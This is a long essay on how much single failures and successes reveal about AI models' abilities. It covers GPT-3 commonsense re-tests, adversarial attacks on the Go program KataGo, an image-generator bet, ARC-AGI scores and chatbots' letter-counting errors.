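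To tell whether knowledge is missing or just hidden, researchers remove whatever might be hiding it and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them objects floating in mid-air, they stared longer than at objects resting on something. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead, but he still never acquired its grammar.

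Firestone describes both outcomes in image-recognition programs. Some programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People given the same restriction agreed with the programs more often than chance. Other programs couldn't learn to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best program was still no better than chance after a million. Neither a restricted list of answers nor sharper human eyesight could explain that gap, so Firestone accepts it as a deep difference.

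People make many mistakes that nobody treats as signs of a deep flaw. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, but the mistake doesn't show that they can't add. Alexander describes making a mistake himself. GPT-3 had muddled a story about buying a boy a top, and he called it "the top prompt" in his article. Each time he reread the article, he thought the phrase meant the first prompt on the page.

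Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Since people make mistakes too, one mistake is not enough to infer that a machine is incompetent. But making the same mistakes as people is no reason to infer competence. Marcus's *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* points out that people are lousy at arithmetic, and that nobody should declare a machine generally intelligent because it makes arithmetic errors.

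Gwern (2020) gave GPT-3's users a rule about sampling, or drawing answers from the model: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that when GPT-3 failed, he nearly always found another prompt and other settings that worked. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident.

Sampling settings can make one failure look like many. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* noted that testers could set GPT-3 to always choose the most likely next token. It would then give the same answer on every run, so 20 wrong answers in a row would be no more informative than one. Drawing several answers at random and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability might have produced the right answer almost every time.

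Taken literally, though, Gwern's rule makes it impossible to show that a model can't do something, since nobody can try every prompt. It also encourages people to reword a question until the right answer appears, which is how a developer gets a good demonstration. Marcus and Davis found a wording that worked for the juice story. When they turned it into a question with two options, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe mixture", but random guessing would have been right half the time. Replacing the grape juice with bleach would have been a useful further test, because a model that could distinguish safe drinks from dangerous ones should then have switched to "dangerous".

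They objected that nobody can know in advance which wordings will work. That is a good argument against relying on GPT-3, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

A prompt that repairs one failure may cause another. One user's prompt told GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real". Davis tested a version that also allowed "I don't know", and reported every run. GPT-3 sometimes dismissed meaningful questions as nonsense, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

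### A superhuman program with a blind spot

People can always argue about whether a language model had any competence to begin with, but that is much harder with KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent.

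These losses barely affect the case for KataGo's average strength. It still beats the best human players, and someone who saw only its losses would badly underrate it. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

The losses do reveal a gap in what KataGo has learned. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained opponents beat all of them. One defence trained KataGo on positions from the original attack. KataGo then stopped losing to the original opponent, but a retrained opponent won most games with a slight variant of the same strategy. The programs had failed to learn about a kind of shape that amateurs easily learn to handle. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in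 Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed such exploits among the imperfections of Go programs.

Marcus's point about repairs holds for KataGo, where fixing the known examples left the class of failures in place. But his conclusion would not follow. KataGo beats every human professional, so it must have learned a great deal about Go, which shows that a highly competent system can still have a gap that a beginner would notice.

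The gap matters a great deal for reliability. An ordinary opponent would rarely find it by chance, but one who knows about it can exploit it in game after game, however strong KataGo is on average.

### From one model to all models of its kind

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional neural network, a design they suspected of relying too much on local detail and missing larger patterns. They trained a strong Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, and found that it had the same weakness. That ruled out the convolutional design as the cause and left training by self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, as a likely candidate.

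A claim that language models will never do something needs similar support. Marcus and Davis do offer a mechanism. They argue that systems like GPT-3 learn how words relate to other words, but not about the world. If they are right, more text will improve the imitation without producing understanding. But a list of failures can't establish this on its own, because a model that was merely too small might fail in the same way.

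Marcus denies claiming to have proved his case. He calls the failures "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%. They disagreed more about whether AI will have to include symbol manipulation (explicit operations on stored facts and rules). Marcus put the chance of that at 80% and Alexander at 34%.

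One later success is enough to refute a claim that something will never happen. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could take in whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. But if the successful system combined a language model with symbolic methods, he would claim at least a moral victory. Developers have changed much more than size since GPT-3, so Marcus and his critics could easily disagree about whether a success counts.

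### When one failure is enough

None of these difficulties arise when a single mistake would be intolerable. Marcus cites an exchange published by the company Nabla, in which a user told GPT-3 that they felt very bad and asked whether they should kill themselves. GPT-3 replied that it thought they should. If a medical chatbot must never give that answer, one genuine case shows that GPT-3 was unfit for the job, no matter how many conversations the testers tried first or that they were looking for failures.

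Searching for the worst case is also the most practical way to test such a requirement. Suppose a hospital will accept a dangerous answer at most once in 10 million conversations. To be 95% confident that a chatbot meets that standard, testers would need about 30 million randomly chosen conversations without a failure. A critic who finds one failure among 1,000 typical conversations has strong evidence that the chatbot doesn't meet it.

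If the critic used unusual prompts, the failure is weaker evidence about what ordinary patients would experience, but it may be strong evidence about what a malicious user could do. Such a user would look for weaknesses as the critic did, so selecting for failures makes the test more realistic.

This defence doesn't apply to every viral failure. A silly story about a sawn door harms nobody, so the number of tries still matters. It also matters for serious mistakes when the alternative makes them too. A hospital choosing between a chatbot and overworked staff needs to know how often each gives dangerous advice, which one terrible answer from either can't show.

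### What a single success shows

One success refutes the claim that a model can never do a task, but it doesn't show that the model does it reliably. The model may even have succeeded without the underlying ability, which Firestone calls "performance without competence".

When a model answers correctly, luck is the simplest explanation to check. A right answer to a question with two options is weak evidence of ability because a random guess would be right half the time, but a random guess at a ten-digit number would be right once in 10 billion times. So for tasks with many possible wrong answers, one success is better evidence about ability than one failure, provided the model hadn't seen the answer before.

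Memory is harder to rule out. Gwern could not get GPT-3 to write new variations on Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" under any settings. Even when he edited in lines where the sword bounced off the monster, GPT-3 went back to reciting chunks of the original. Someone who saw only those verses and didn't know the poem would have thought GPT-3 a brilliant poet. His rule that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge needs a qualification, since these samples showed only that GPT-3 had memorized Carroll's text. For a published puzzle, the best check is to change a detail so that the remembered answer becomes wrong.

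## What happened when critics' examples were run on later models

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 had got wrong. He and Davis published a critique of GPT-3 that August. Two years later, Alexander gave prompts from both to a newer version of GPT-3, and one of his readers later tried the same prompts on GPT-4. Most of the prompts and answers are public, so anyone can see what changed and dispute the grades.

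### Fifteen prompts and two newer models

*My Bet* covers nine prompts from the GPT-2 list. Each is the beginning of a text that the model had to continue. Four of them, slightly shortened, went as follows.

| Beginning of the text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 (2022 version) | Alexander's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| I put two trophies on a table and add another; the total is | "five trophies" | "three" | Right |
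| I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent | "English" | "German" | Right |
| If you drop an anvil on your foot, your foot will tend to | "cramp up" | "bleed" | Doubtful |
| A bottle of water breaks and empties; what is left is roughly | "6-8 drops of beer" | "a third of a litre of water" | Wrong |

Alexander graded the answers himself and counted between five and seven of the nine as right, depending on how strict one wants to be.

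He then tried six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. He scored the newer version 4.5 out of six, giving four answers full marks, one half a mark and one no marks. Asked where the clothes from the dry cleaner's were, it answered that they were at the dry cleaner's. The lawyer with the stained trousers still chose the bathing suit, but the newer version added that this wasn't normal court attire and suggested some excuses. In the story that got no marks, Penny warns a friend not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and the newer version continued, "He will like a bottom."

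In 2023 Alexander's reader reported that GPT-4 got all 15 prompts right. The reader had first told the model to complete each prompt in 50 words or fewer, and was the only judge of the answers.

Some of the GPT-2 failures may have disappeared much sooner than these dates suggest. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an earlier forum post, describes trying Marcus's examples on GPT-3 as questions to a fictional Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as answering clearly and correctly. GPT-3 answered all of them well. But the tester had changed both the model and the form of the question, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model unless GPT-2 is given the same prompt.

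### What counts as a right answer

Alexander defended several GPT-3 answers that Marcus would call wrong. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 wrote "Spanish", but Marcus wanted "English" because Trenton is in New Jersey. Americans rarely tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so someone from Trenton who boasts of being fluent in a language probably means another one. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of a person who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

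For *Humans vs. Gary Marcus*, Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, asked its own workers to complete five of the disputed prompts. Of 15 people who continued the lawyer's story, six put him in the bathing suit, seven put him in trousers, and two avoided the issue. A third of the answers to the prompt about where someone grew up named an unexpected language. One worker wrote that a native of the Greek island of Mykonos spoke Dothraki, a language invented for *Game of Thrones*.

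The test shows that someone who knows the sensible continuation can still write a silly one. It doesn't show that people lack common sense about court dress, since these workers were obviously joking. The company that ran the test also has developers as customers, so it isn't neutral.

The re-tests are also harder to interpret because continuing a story is different from answering a question. OpenAI had trained the 2022 version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it often ended a story by offering practical advice. Some answers may have changed from "wrong" to "right" because the model now treated the prompts as questions, whether or not it had learned anything new about tables or trousers.

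Davis and Marcus ran the six GPT-3 prompts themselves that June and graded the answers more strictly than Alexander had, counting three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. They marked down the juice story because the model wrote that the mixture was "not going to taste great", which they found far-fetched for a teaspoon of grape juice. They failed the bathing-suit answer partly because it suggested that a court might allow one in hot weather. The graders on both sides had a public position to defend and knew which model had written the answers.

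### Running the whole list again

Davis complained of lenient marking, but his more serious complaint was that Alexander had re-run only the prompts that the old version got wrong. As Davis and Marcus (2022) wrote in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, "he could only detect improvement, not deterioration". A later model can fail a prompt that an earlier one answered correctly. Developers try to raise average performance, and their training methods don't guarantee that a new model will solve every problem the old one did.

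To check whether results had got worse on any of the tests, the two reran nearly everything they had tried in 2020. That year they had run about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings, for a total of 157 tests. They graded 45% of the answers as successes, 45% as failures and 10% as flawed. In 2022 they ran 80 prompts once each and got 50% successes, 40% failures and 10% flawed. This gain was far smaller than the one Alexander found, because he had picked only failures and so started from zero.

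GPT-3's answers to some prompts improved between 2020 and 2022. In response to a prompt about a sack of flour soaked by heavy rain in a garage, the 2020 version suggested drying the flour out, while the 2022 version had the baker go to the shop for more. Answers to other prompts got worse. Given six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, the 2020 version correctly answered that there are seven, but the 2022 version answered "5".

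With so few tests, a gain of five percentage points could easily be luck. Assuming the tests are independent, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. Davis and Marcus also write that the 2022 version was much less likely to give "risibly bizarre answers" or wander off the subject, a change the strict grades don't reflect.

Sampling settings matter even more. Marcus and Davis published every answer and its grade in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). In about half of the runs, GPT-3 always chose the most likely next token (temperature 0), and in the rest it chose tokens partly at random (temperature 0.7). By their grades, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 of the first 21 prompts they ran both ways at temperature 0, and on only two of them at 0.7. The grade changed on 14 of the 21 prompts, even though the model and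 month were the same.

The 2022 re-run used a temperature of 0.7 throughout and had eight successes on those 21 prompts. That was a good deal worse than GPT-3's earlier results at temperature 0, but better than its two successes at 0.7. The comparison at 0.7 is fairer, although the two runs differed in some other settings, and it suggests that the headline figures of 45% and 50% understate the progress. Nobody in 2022 reported running the new version at temperature 0, so there is no matching comparison at that setting.

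Marcus and Davis warned in 2020 that their totals were "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the list to measure progress. They were right, and the warning also applies to their own re-run. Still, including the prompts that GPT-3 had passed improved on Alexander's method.

### Why failures seem to repair themselves

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing any prompt each time it runs. A critic runs 100 prompts once and publishes the 30 that fail. If someone runs those 30 again, each has a 70% chance of passing, so about 21 will pass. Because of this regression to the mean, it will look as if the developer has fixed most of the failures, although the model hasn't changed.

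On a second run, about 21 of the other 70 prompts will fail. With the nine that fail twice, that makes about 30 failures, as many as before. Someone who re-runs only the published failures will miss the new ones.

The effect is smaller when some prompts fail consistently. If 20 of the 100 prompts always fail and the other 80 each fail one time in eight, the first run still produces about 30 failures, but only about nine of those prompts pass on the second run. If the model always chooses the most likely token, every prompt that failed the first time fails again.

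Marcus and Davis kept only prompts that had gone wrong in the game AI Dungeon. When they ran these prompts on GPT-3 itself, 45% of the answers were successes. Differences between the game and the model must account for some of these successes, but chance probably does too.

In 2020, GPT-3 had already passed at least two of Alexander's six prompts at one of the two settings used. At temperature 0, it wrote a story in which someone saws a door in half. At the other setting, someone takes the table apart instead, which Marcus and Davis graded a success. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette turned into the history of a cremation association at one setting and ended sensibly at the other. Alexander counted both prompts among the four failures that the newer version corrected.

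Marcus suggested that Alexander's 4.5 out of six may have been a fluke, and for these six prompts alone that is quite possible. If the old GPT-3 had a 45% chance of passing each prompt on a fresh run, it would have passed 2.7 of the six on average, and four or more about a quarter of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for GPT-4's result, because even a model with a 70% chance of passing each of the 15 prompts would get them all right less than once in 200 attempts.

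To separate luck from progress, a tester has to rerun both the old and new models several times, including on prompts that the old one passed. If a new model in the example above fails only 15% of the time, it will pass about 25 or 26 of the 30 published failures. The old model would have passed 21 of them on a second try, so only four or five of the new model's passes reflect progress. Repeated runs would also show whether the answer about the frogs reflected a real decline or chance.

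Larger collections have the same problem when they are built from a model's mistakes. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model makes any errors, a tester can collect enough of them to make a test on which it scores zero. Very similar models will also do badly on that test, however able they are. A low score on such a test is therefore almost no evidence of how often a model fails, and the first improvement on it is partly due to how the examples were selected.

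### Did the models learn the answers?

Once a failure is famous, a later model may pass because the prompt and its answer were in the training data. People had suspected something similar even before Alexander's test. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes asking GPT-3 questions it had previously failed. GPT-3 had once answered a question about a supposed correlation with Donald Trump's tweets by rambling about the prices of corn and krill. Now it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation.

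*A skeptical eye on OpenAI and GPT-3* (2022), a discussion thread about the affair, quotes another case, in which GPT-3 was asked whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 had once answered that this depended on whether the person had a TV. Later it sensibly advised against it, twice in the same words. The thread also quotes a suggestion that the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI had hired to write good answers could fix thousands of such queries a day.

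Getting the same answer every time is weak evidence that somebody wrote that answer by hand. Davis and Marcus found the 2022 version much less variable in general. When they and Alexander separately ran the story about the lawyer, the first 15 words of the two answers were almost identical. Both answers then made excuses for wearing a bathing suit to court, which it seems unlikely a contractor would have written as a correction.

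The contractors' answers could still have helped indirectly, by teaching the model to answer sensibly in general. That would be ordinary training, and any improvement that carried over to new questions would be real.

Later models may also have copied the right answers from the web. The pages that made these failures famous mostly repeat the wrong answers, which are unlikely to teach a model the right ones, but critics also explain what the model should have written. In their 2020 notes, Marcus and Davis say that the natural way to get the wide table into the living room is to tip it on its side or take off its legs. In Alexander's re-test, GPT-3's answer was to remove the legs. It may have learned this from the notes or just given the obvious answer, and one prompt isn't enough to determine which.

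The usual check for memorisation is to reword the prompt. If a model passes the famous version but fails a new one of the same difficulty, it has probably memorised the answer. Alexander had tried only one similar example per prompt. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of prompts and found that it did equally well, but that is too few to show much. A model that failed one reworded prompt in five would still get both right 64% of the time.

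Reworded prompts can also make a newer model seem to have improved more than it did. Alexander's similar examples weren't selected for the old model's failures, so the old model might have passed many of them too. They are useful for detecting memorisation, but they can't show that the newer model improved unless the tester also runs the old one on them.

The full list contains some groups of similar examples, and anyone who tried only one example from a group could have got the wrong impression. In four versions of the drink story, the thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice, bleach, lubricant or suntan lotion to the cranberry juice. Davis and Marcus graded the 2022 answers on bleach and lubricant as successes and the one on grape juice as flawed. The one on suntan lotion failed because GPT-3 wrote that the lotion would have no effect on the drink. The story about Jack's top also appears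 twice in almost the same words. In one run Penny predicts that Jack "will make you buy him a top", a failure, and in the other that he "will like a book", a success.

Davis also published a second batch of GPT-3 experiments in 2022, titled *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He calls the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten correct answers to one story, but that the published examples are most of what he ran. This disclosure is more useful than what accompanies most screenshots, although a later tester would need the missing prompts to check whether a newer model fails where GPT-3 succeeded.

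### A bet with the prompts fixed in advance

Both sides can avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on the prompts and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. In June 2022, Alexander did this for image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time, could draw the things in a description but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader, Vitor, doubted that such systems could follow descriptions like this without an internal model of the world, and the two bet $100 on it.

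They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. A prompt counted as right if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail. Alexander would win if some model got at least three prompts right by June 1, 2025. Gwern would settle any dispute.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander credited Google's Imagen with three of the five prompts. Google wouldn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the humans with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, had the company's evaluators judge the same images. They accepted only the cat in the top hat, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

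He had credited his own side with two prompts too many out of five. That is a reason for some caution about his GPT-3 grades, since he had assigned those alone three months earlier.

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports a more careful test of two newer generators, with five raters. Midjourney failed all five prompts. DALL·E 3 passed two, getting nine of ten cats right but only two of ten farmers. Two of its astronaut pictures were close, so Chen asked people who hadn't seen the prompt to describe them. They described the fox in one picture as wearing lipstick but floating in front of the astronaut, and the fox in the other as being in the astronaut's hands but without lipstick. This was a good way to check a disputed grade, because they didn't know what anyone hoped to see.

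By late 2024, some observers thought Google's Imagen 3 was good enough to win the bet. The forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* called its farmer pictures perfect apart from trouble with a filter, but warned that Chen was a very strict grader. That December, Alexander gave Imagen 3 three out of five, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score and let the bet continue. On June 1, 2025, a reader used ChatGPT's 4o model to generate a final set of images. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* scores the set five out of five, and Gwern agreed.

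| Prompt | June 2022 | September 2022 | January 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Child on a llama with a bell on its tail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Woman with a raven that has a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
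| Astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Grader** | Alexander | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Alexander and Gwern |

The table shows roughly how long each failure lasted, from about three months for the cat to three years for the raven and the fox. These are upper limits, because nobody was checking continuously. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so a model that could draw the cat probably existed before the bet.

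The ten-image rule was lenient. A generator that gets a prompt right only 7% of the time has a roughly even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. DALL·E 3's farmer passed with two correct pictures, a success rate most users would call unreliable. So the bet measured whether a generator could manage a scene at all, much as a developer's demonstration does. But everyone knew there were ten attempts, and Chen published how many succeeded. All five 4o pictures were right on the first try, which was better than the rule required.

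Using the same prompts throughout didn't make them a representative sample. The raven scene came from a request that DALL-E 2 had already failed, and the other four were similarly awkward, so the starting score of zero was no surprise. The five prompts were also public for three years. After he won, Alexander tried a new and harder one, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while the raven with the key sits on its shoulder. By then the five original failures were gone, but the 4o model couldn't get this one quite right.

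### Puzzles that stay secret

The ARC-AGI puzzle sets are a stronger test than the bet because their makers keep many of the puzzles secret. In the first two sets, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation behind the puzzles reports top scores only on those it keeps private or semi-private, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers.

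Two people tested the private puzzles of the first set and scored 97% and 98%. For the second set, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept those that at least two people solved. The puzzles are therefore solvable without training, but the average person who tried them may well have scored lower than the 100% that writers often give as the human score.

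The third set, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Early scores were 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to a personal blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By September 3, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the neutral harness.

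Astra's other score, 99.9%, isn't comparable with the early ones because it came from a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so the model could build on earlier work. That harness cost about $19,000 to run, against $26,000 for the neutral one, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls the rise to 62.7% "an enormous jump" and says it is the one the benchmark supports. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

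Regression to the mean can't explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7% on a fixed set of unfamiliar games, and memorised answers are an unlikely explanation because the games are secret. The low starting score, however, is partly a result of the benchmark's design. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that as AI advances, "our benchmarks must advance with them". When models get good at one set, the foundation designs a harder one around what they still can't do. A near-zero score at launch therefore doesn't measure how far models are from people in general, and how quickly the score rises afterwards is more informative.

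### Failures that outlive their models

People keep citing failures long after newer models have stopped making them. Bowman gives the example of a standard reading comprehension test called SQuAD. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could alter the test's passages in ways that misled the best systems but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. BERT, from 2018, scored 64 on the altered test, and XLNet, from 2019, scored 69.

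XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the altered passages than on the originals, down from 42 points for the 2017 system. But later papers often cited the 2017 result without naming the system that produced it. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper that used the result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

Research on the limits of models also appears late. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers about pretrained language models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper on its limits was nearly three years. At EMNLP, another conference later that year, it was two years.

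Some of this delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often need an older model to reproduce an earlier effect. But newer models that worked with almost the same code were available, and they could give very different results. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. Bowman worries that anyone who reviews the literature will compare the successes of the best current systems with the weaknesses of older ones, and then doubt the successes.

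His figures are from 2021 and cover only two conferences, so they may not describe research today. But a similar delay would matter more now. The blog post about ARC-AGI-3 accurately reported a huge gap between people and frontier models, but its scores were out of date within six months of the benchmark's release. A paper that took two years to report the same scores would describe models that their developers had replaced several times.

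## Letter counting since 2024

Chatbots have continued to miscount letters through several generations of models. In mid-2024 people began sharing exchanges in which ChatGPT counted only two r's in "strawberry", and in late 2026 they were still sharing clips of chatbots miscounting the e's in "seventeen". Whether developers have fixed the problem depends on which words one tries and how the product produces its answer.

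### Why spelling is hard for a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, and each token reaches the model as a number. OpenAI has published the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text, that it used for GPT-4. Given "strawberry" on its own, it returns three pieces:

| Token | str | aw | berry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of r's | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If a space comes before the word, as in the middle of a sentence, the whole word becomes one token. Either way, the model doesn't receive the letters. It has to recall from its training which letters each token stands for and then count the r's, and it can go wrong at either step. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) gives the example of a model that fails at the first step because it hasn't learned how many r's are in "str".

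Writing good prose requires very little knowledge of the letters in each word, because the choice of the next word depends on what words mean and how people use them, and hardly ever on how many times a letter appears in them.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, says that a model has an encoding of what "the" means but doesn't know about its letters, according to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*. His claim is slightly too strong, because models can often spell common words when asked. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround that relies on this ability. The user first asks for a list of the letters in "strawberry", then asks how many r's are in the list, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer correctly. Each listed letter usually gets its own token, so the model no longer has to recall the spelling while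 it counts.

Husk's videos show the two steps, spelling and counting, failing separately. In the September 2026 clip, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but counted three E's. A later clip had more than 4 million views by November, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A test with an AI teacher goes wrong over the word ‘seventeen’*. In it, an AI tutor spelled the word S-E-V-E-E-N, for which three is the right count. But Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many ‘E’s are in ‘seventeen.’* gives more of the exchange, in which the tutor eventually spells the word correctly and still answers three.

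### Whether tokens explain every error

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the newest evidence for the token explanation. It tested eight open models (models that anyone can download) on English words and random strings of the same length. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random strings should have been harder. Tokenizers put about 3.2 letters in each token of an English word but only 1.9 in each token of a random string, so the model has less to recall about each token in a random string.

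Their results don't fit the simplest version of the explanation, that a model can't see the letters inside a token. In one task the models had to count the letters in a word. Without written-out reasoning or worked examples, they were right on 43 of the 44 English words that formed a single token, even though a single token hides every letter. On words of six or more tokens they were right only 46% of the time. Single-token words tend to be short and common, so the models had probably learned their lengths, whereas for a long word they had to add up the lengths of several pieces. One model counted eleven letters in the ten-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

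Other researchers attribute more of the problem to counting. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that models could recognise the letters in a word but not count them. Word frequency had no significant effect on errors. Errors rose most with the number of letters that occur more than once, and most models failed on words in which a letter occurs more than twice. That fits "strawberry" and "seventeen" well, but GPT-5 also miscounted the b's in "blueberry", which has only two.

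*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested the token explanation by splitting the word in question into single-letter tokens. This didn't help, and the paper rejects the explanation. But the test changed the tokens only at question time. The models had been trained on ordinary tokens and had seldom processed words split this way, so a model trained on single letters from the beginning might still do better.

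Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied small models from three families. They asked how many times a letter occurs in a word and took the most likely next token as the model's answer. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The models did little better, and some answered "one" to nearly everything. Yet a simple classifier could read letter counts from the models' internal values in the early and middle stages of computation. Components near the end then often lowered the probability of the correct answer.

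A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, Datta and colleagues also copied internal values from one run into another and measured how the answer changed. Their largest models had nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and none could write out any steps, so the finding may not carry over to frontier models. Still, it suggests that a model can fail to give a count it has already computed in some form. Tokens explain why a language model has to recall spelling, but they probably don't explain every wrong count.

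Missing spelling information may also make models worse at other tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes adding information about each token's letters to the numbers that represent it. With this change, models of several sizes did better on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

People often use the token explanation to excuse wrong letter counts. Sarkar calls this the "mechanismal defence", under which a wrong count is about as meaningful as a chatbot's inability to fry an egg. He objects that this defence only shifts the blame to the user for asking. The comparison also fails because a chatbot asked to fry an egg will usually say it can't, whereas ChatGPT gave a number and defended it.

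### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

In *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, w_c_online (2024) confirmed the mistake on June 19, 2024, and fixed it by adding one line to the prompt. By August the example had gone viral. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a blog post, quotes an exchange in which ChatGPT counts one r in "straw" and two in "berry", adds them to get three, and then maintains that the whole word has only two. The blogger tried the question and got the same wrong answer.

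The press picked it up at the end of that month, as Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* records. Reports were also circulating then about an OpenAI project called Strawberry. In September the project became o1-preview, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *Primer* says OpenAI chose the code name intentionally. But OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said the company had picked a random word and the match was a coincidence.

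The *Primer* reports that o1-preview correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" after about 22 seconds. GPT-4o was still answering "two" on the morning of September 26, according to Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024). So in the autumn of 2024, whether ChatGPT got the count right depended on which model the user had picked.

Reasoning models could still make serious mistakes with letters. In January 2025 a journalist asked DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, for a paragraph in which the second letters of each sentence spelled "CODE". R1 used the first letters instead and presented them as the second, according to Language Log's *AI systems still can't count*.

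With GPT-5, OpenAI largely took over the choice of mode. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system that decides when to answer quickly and when to think for longer. On launch day, August 7, 2025, Healy (2025) posted a conversation in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and defended its count at length. One of his students tried the same question and got the correct answer. Sherwood News contrasted the exchange with OpenAI's boasts about mathematics contests, and added that GPT-5 had listed Indiana and Illinois among the states with an R in their names.

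OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the part of the system that chooses the mode had been broken that day. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who bypassed that part and sent the question straight to GPT-5's chat model kept getting wrong answers. The same chat model got "strawberry" right in all 100 runs.

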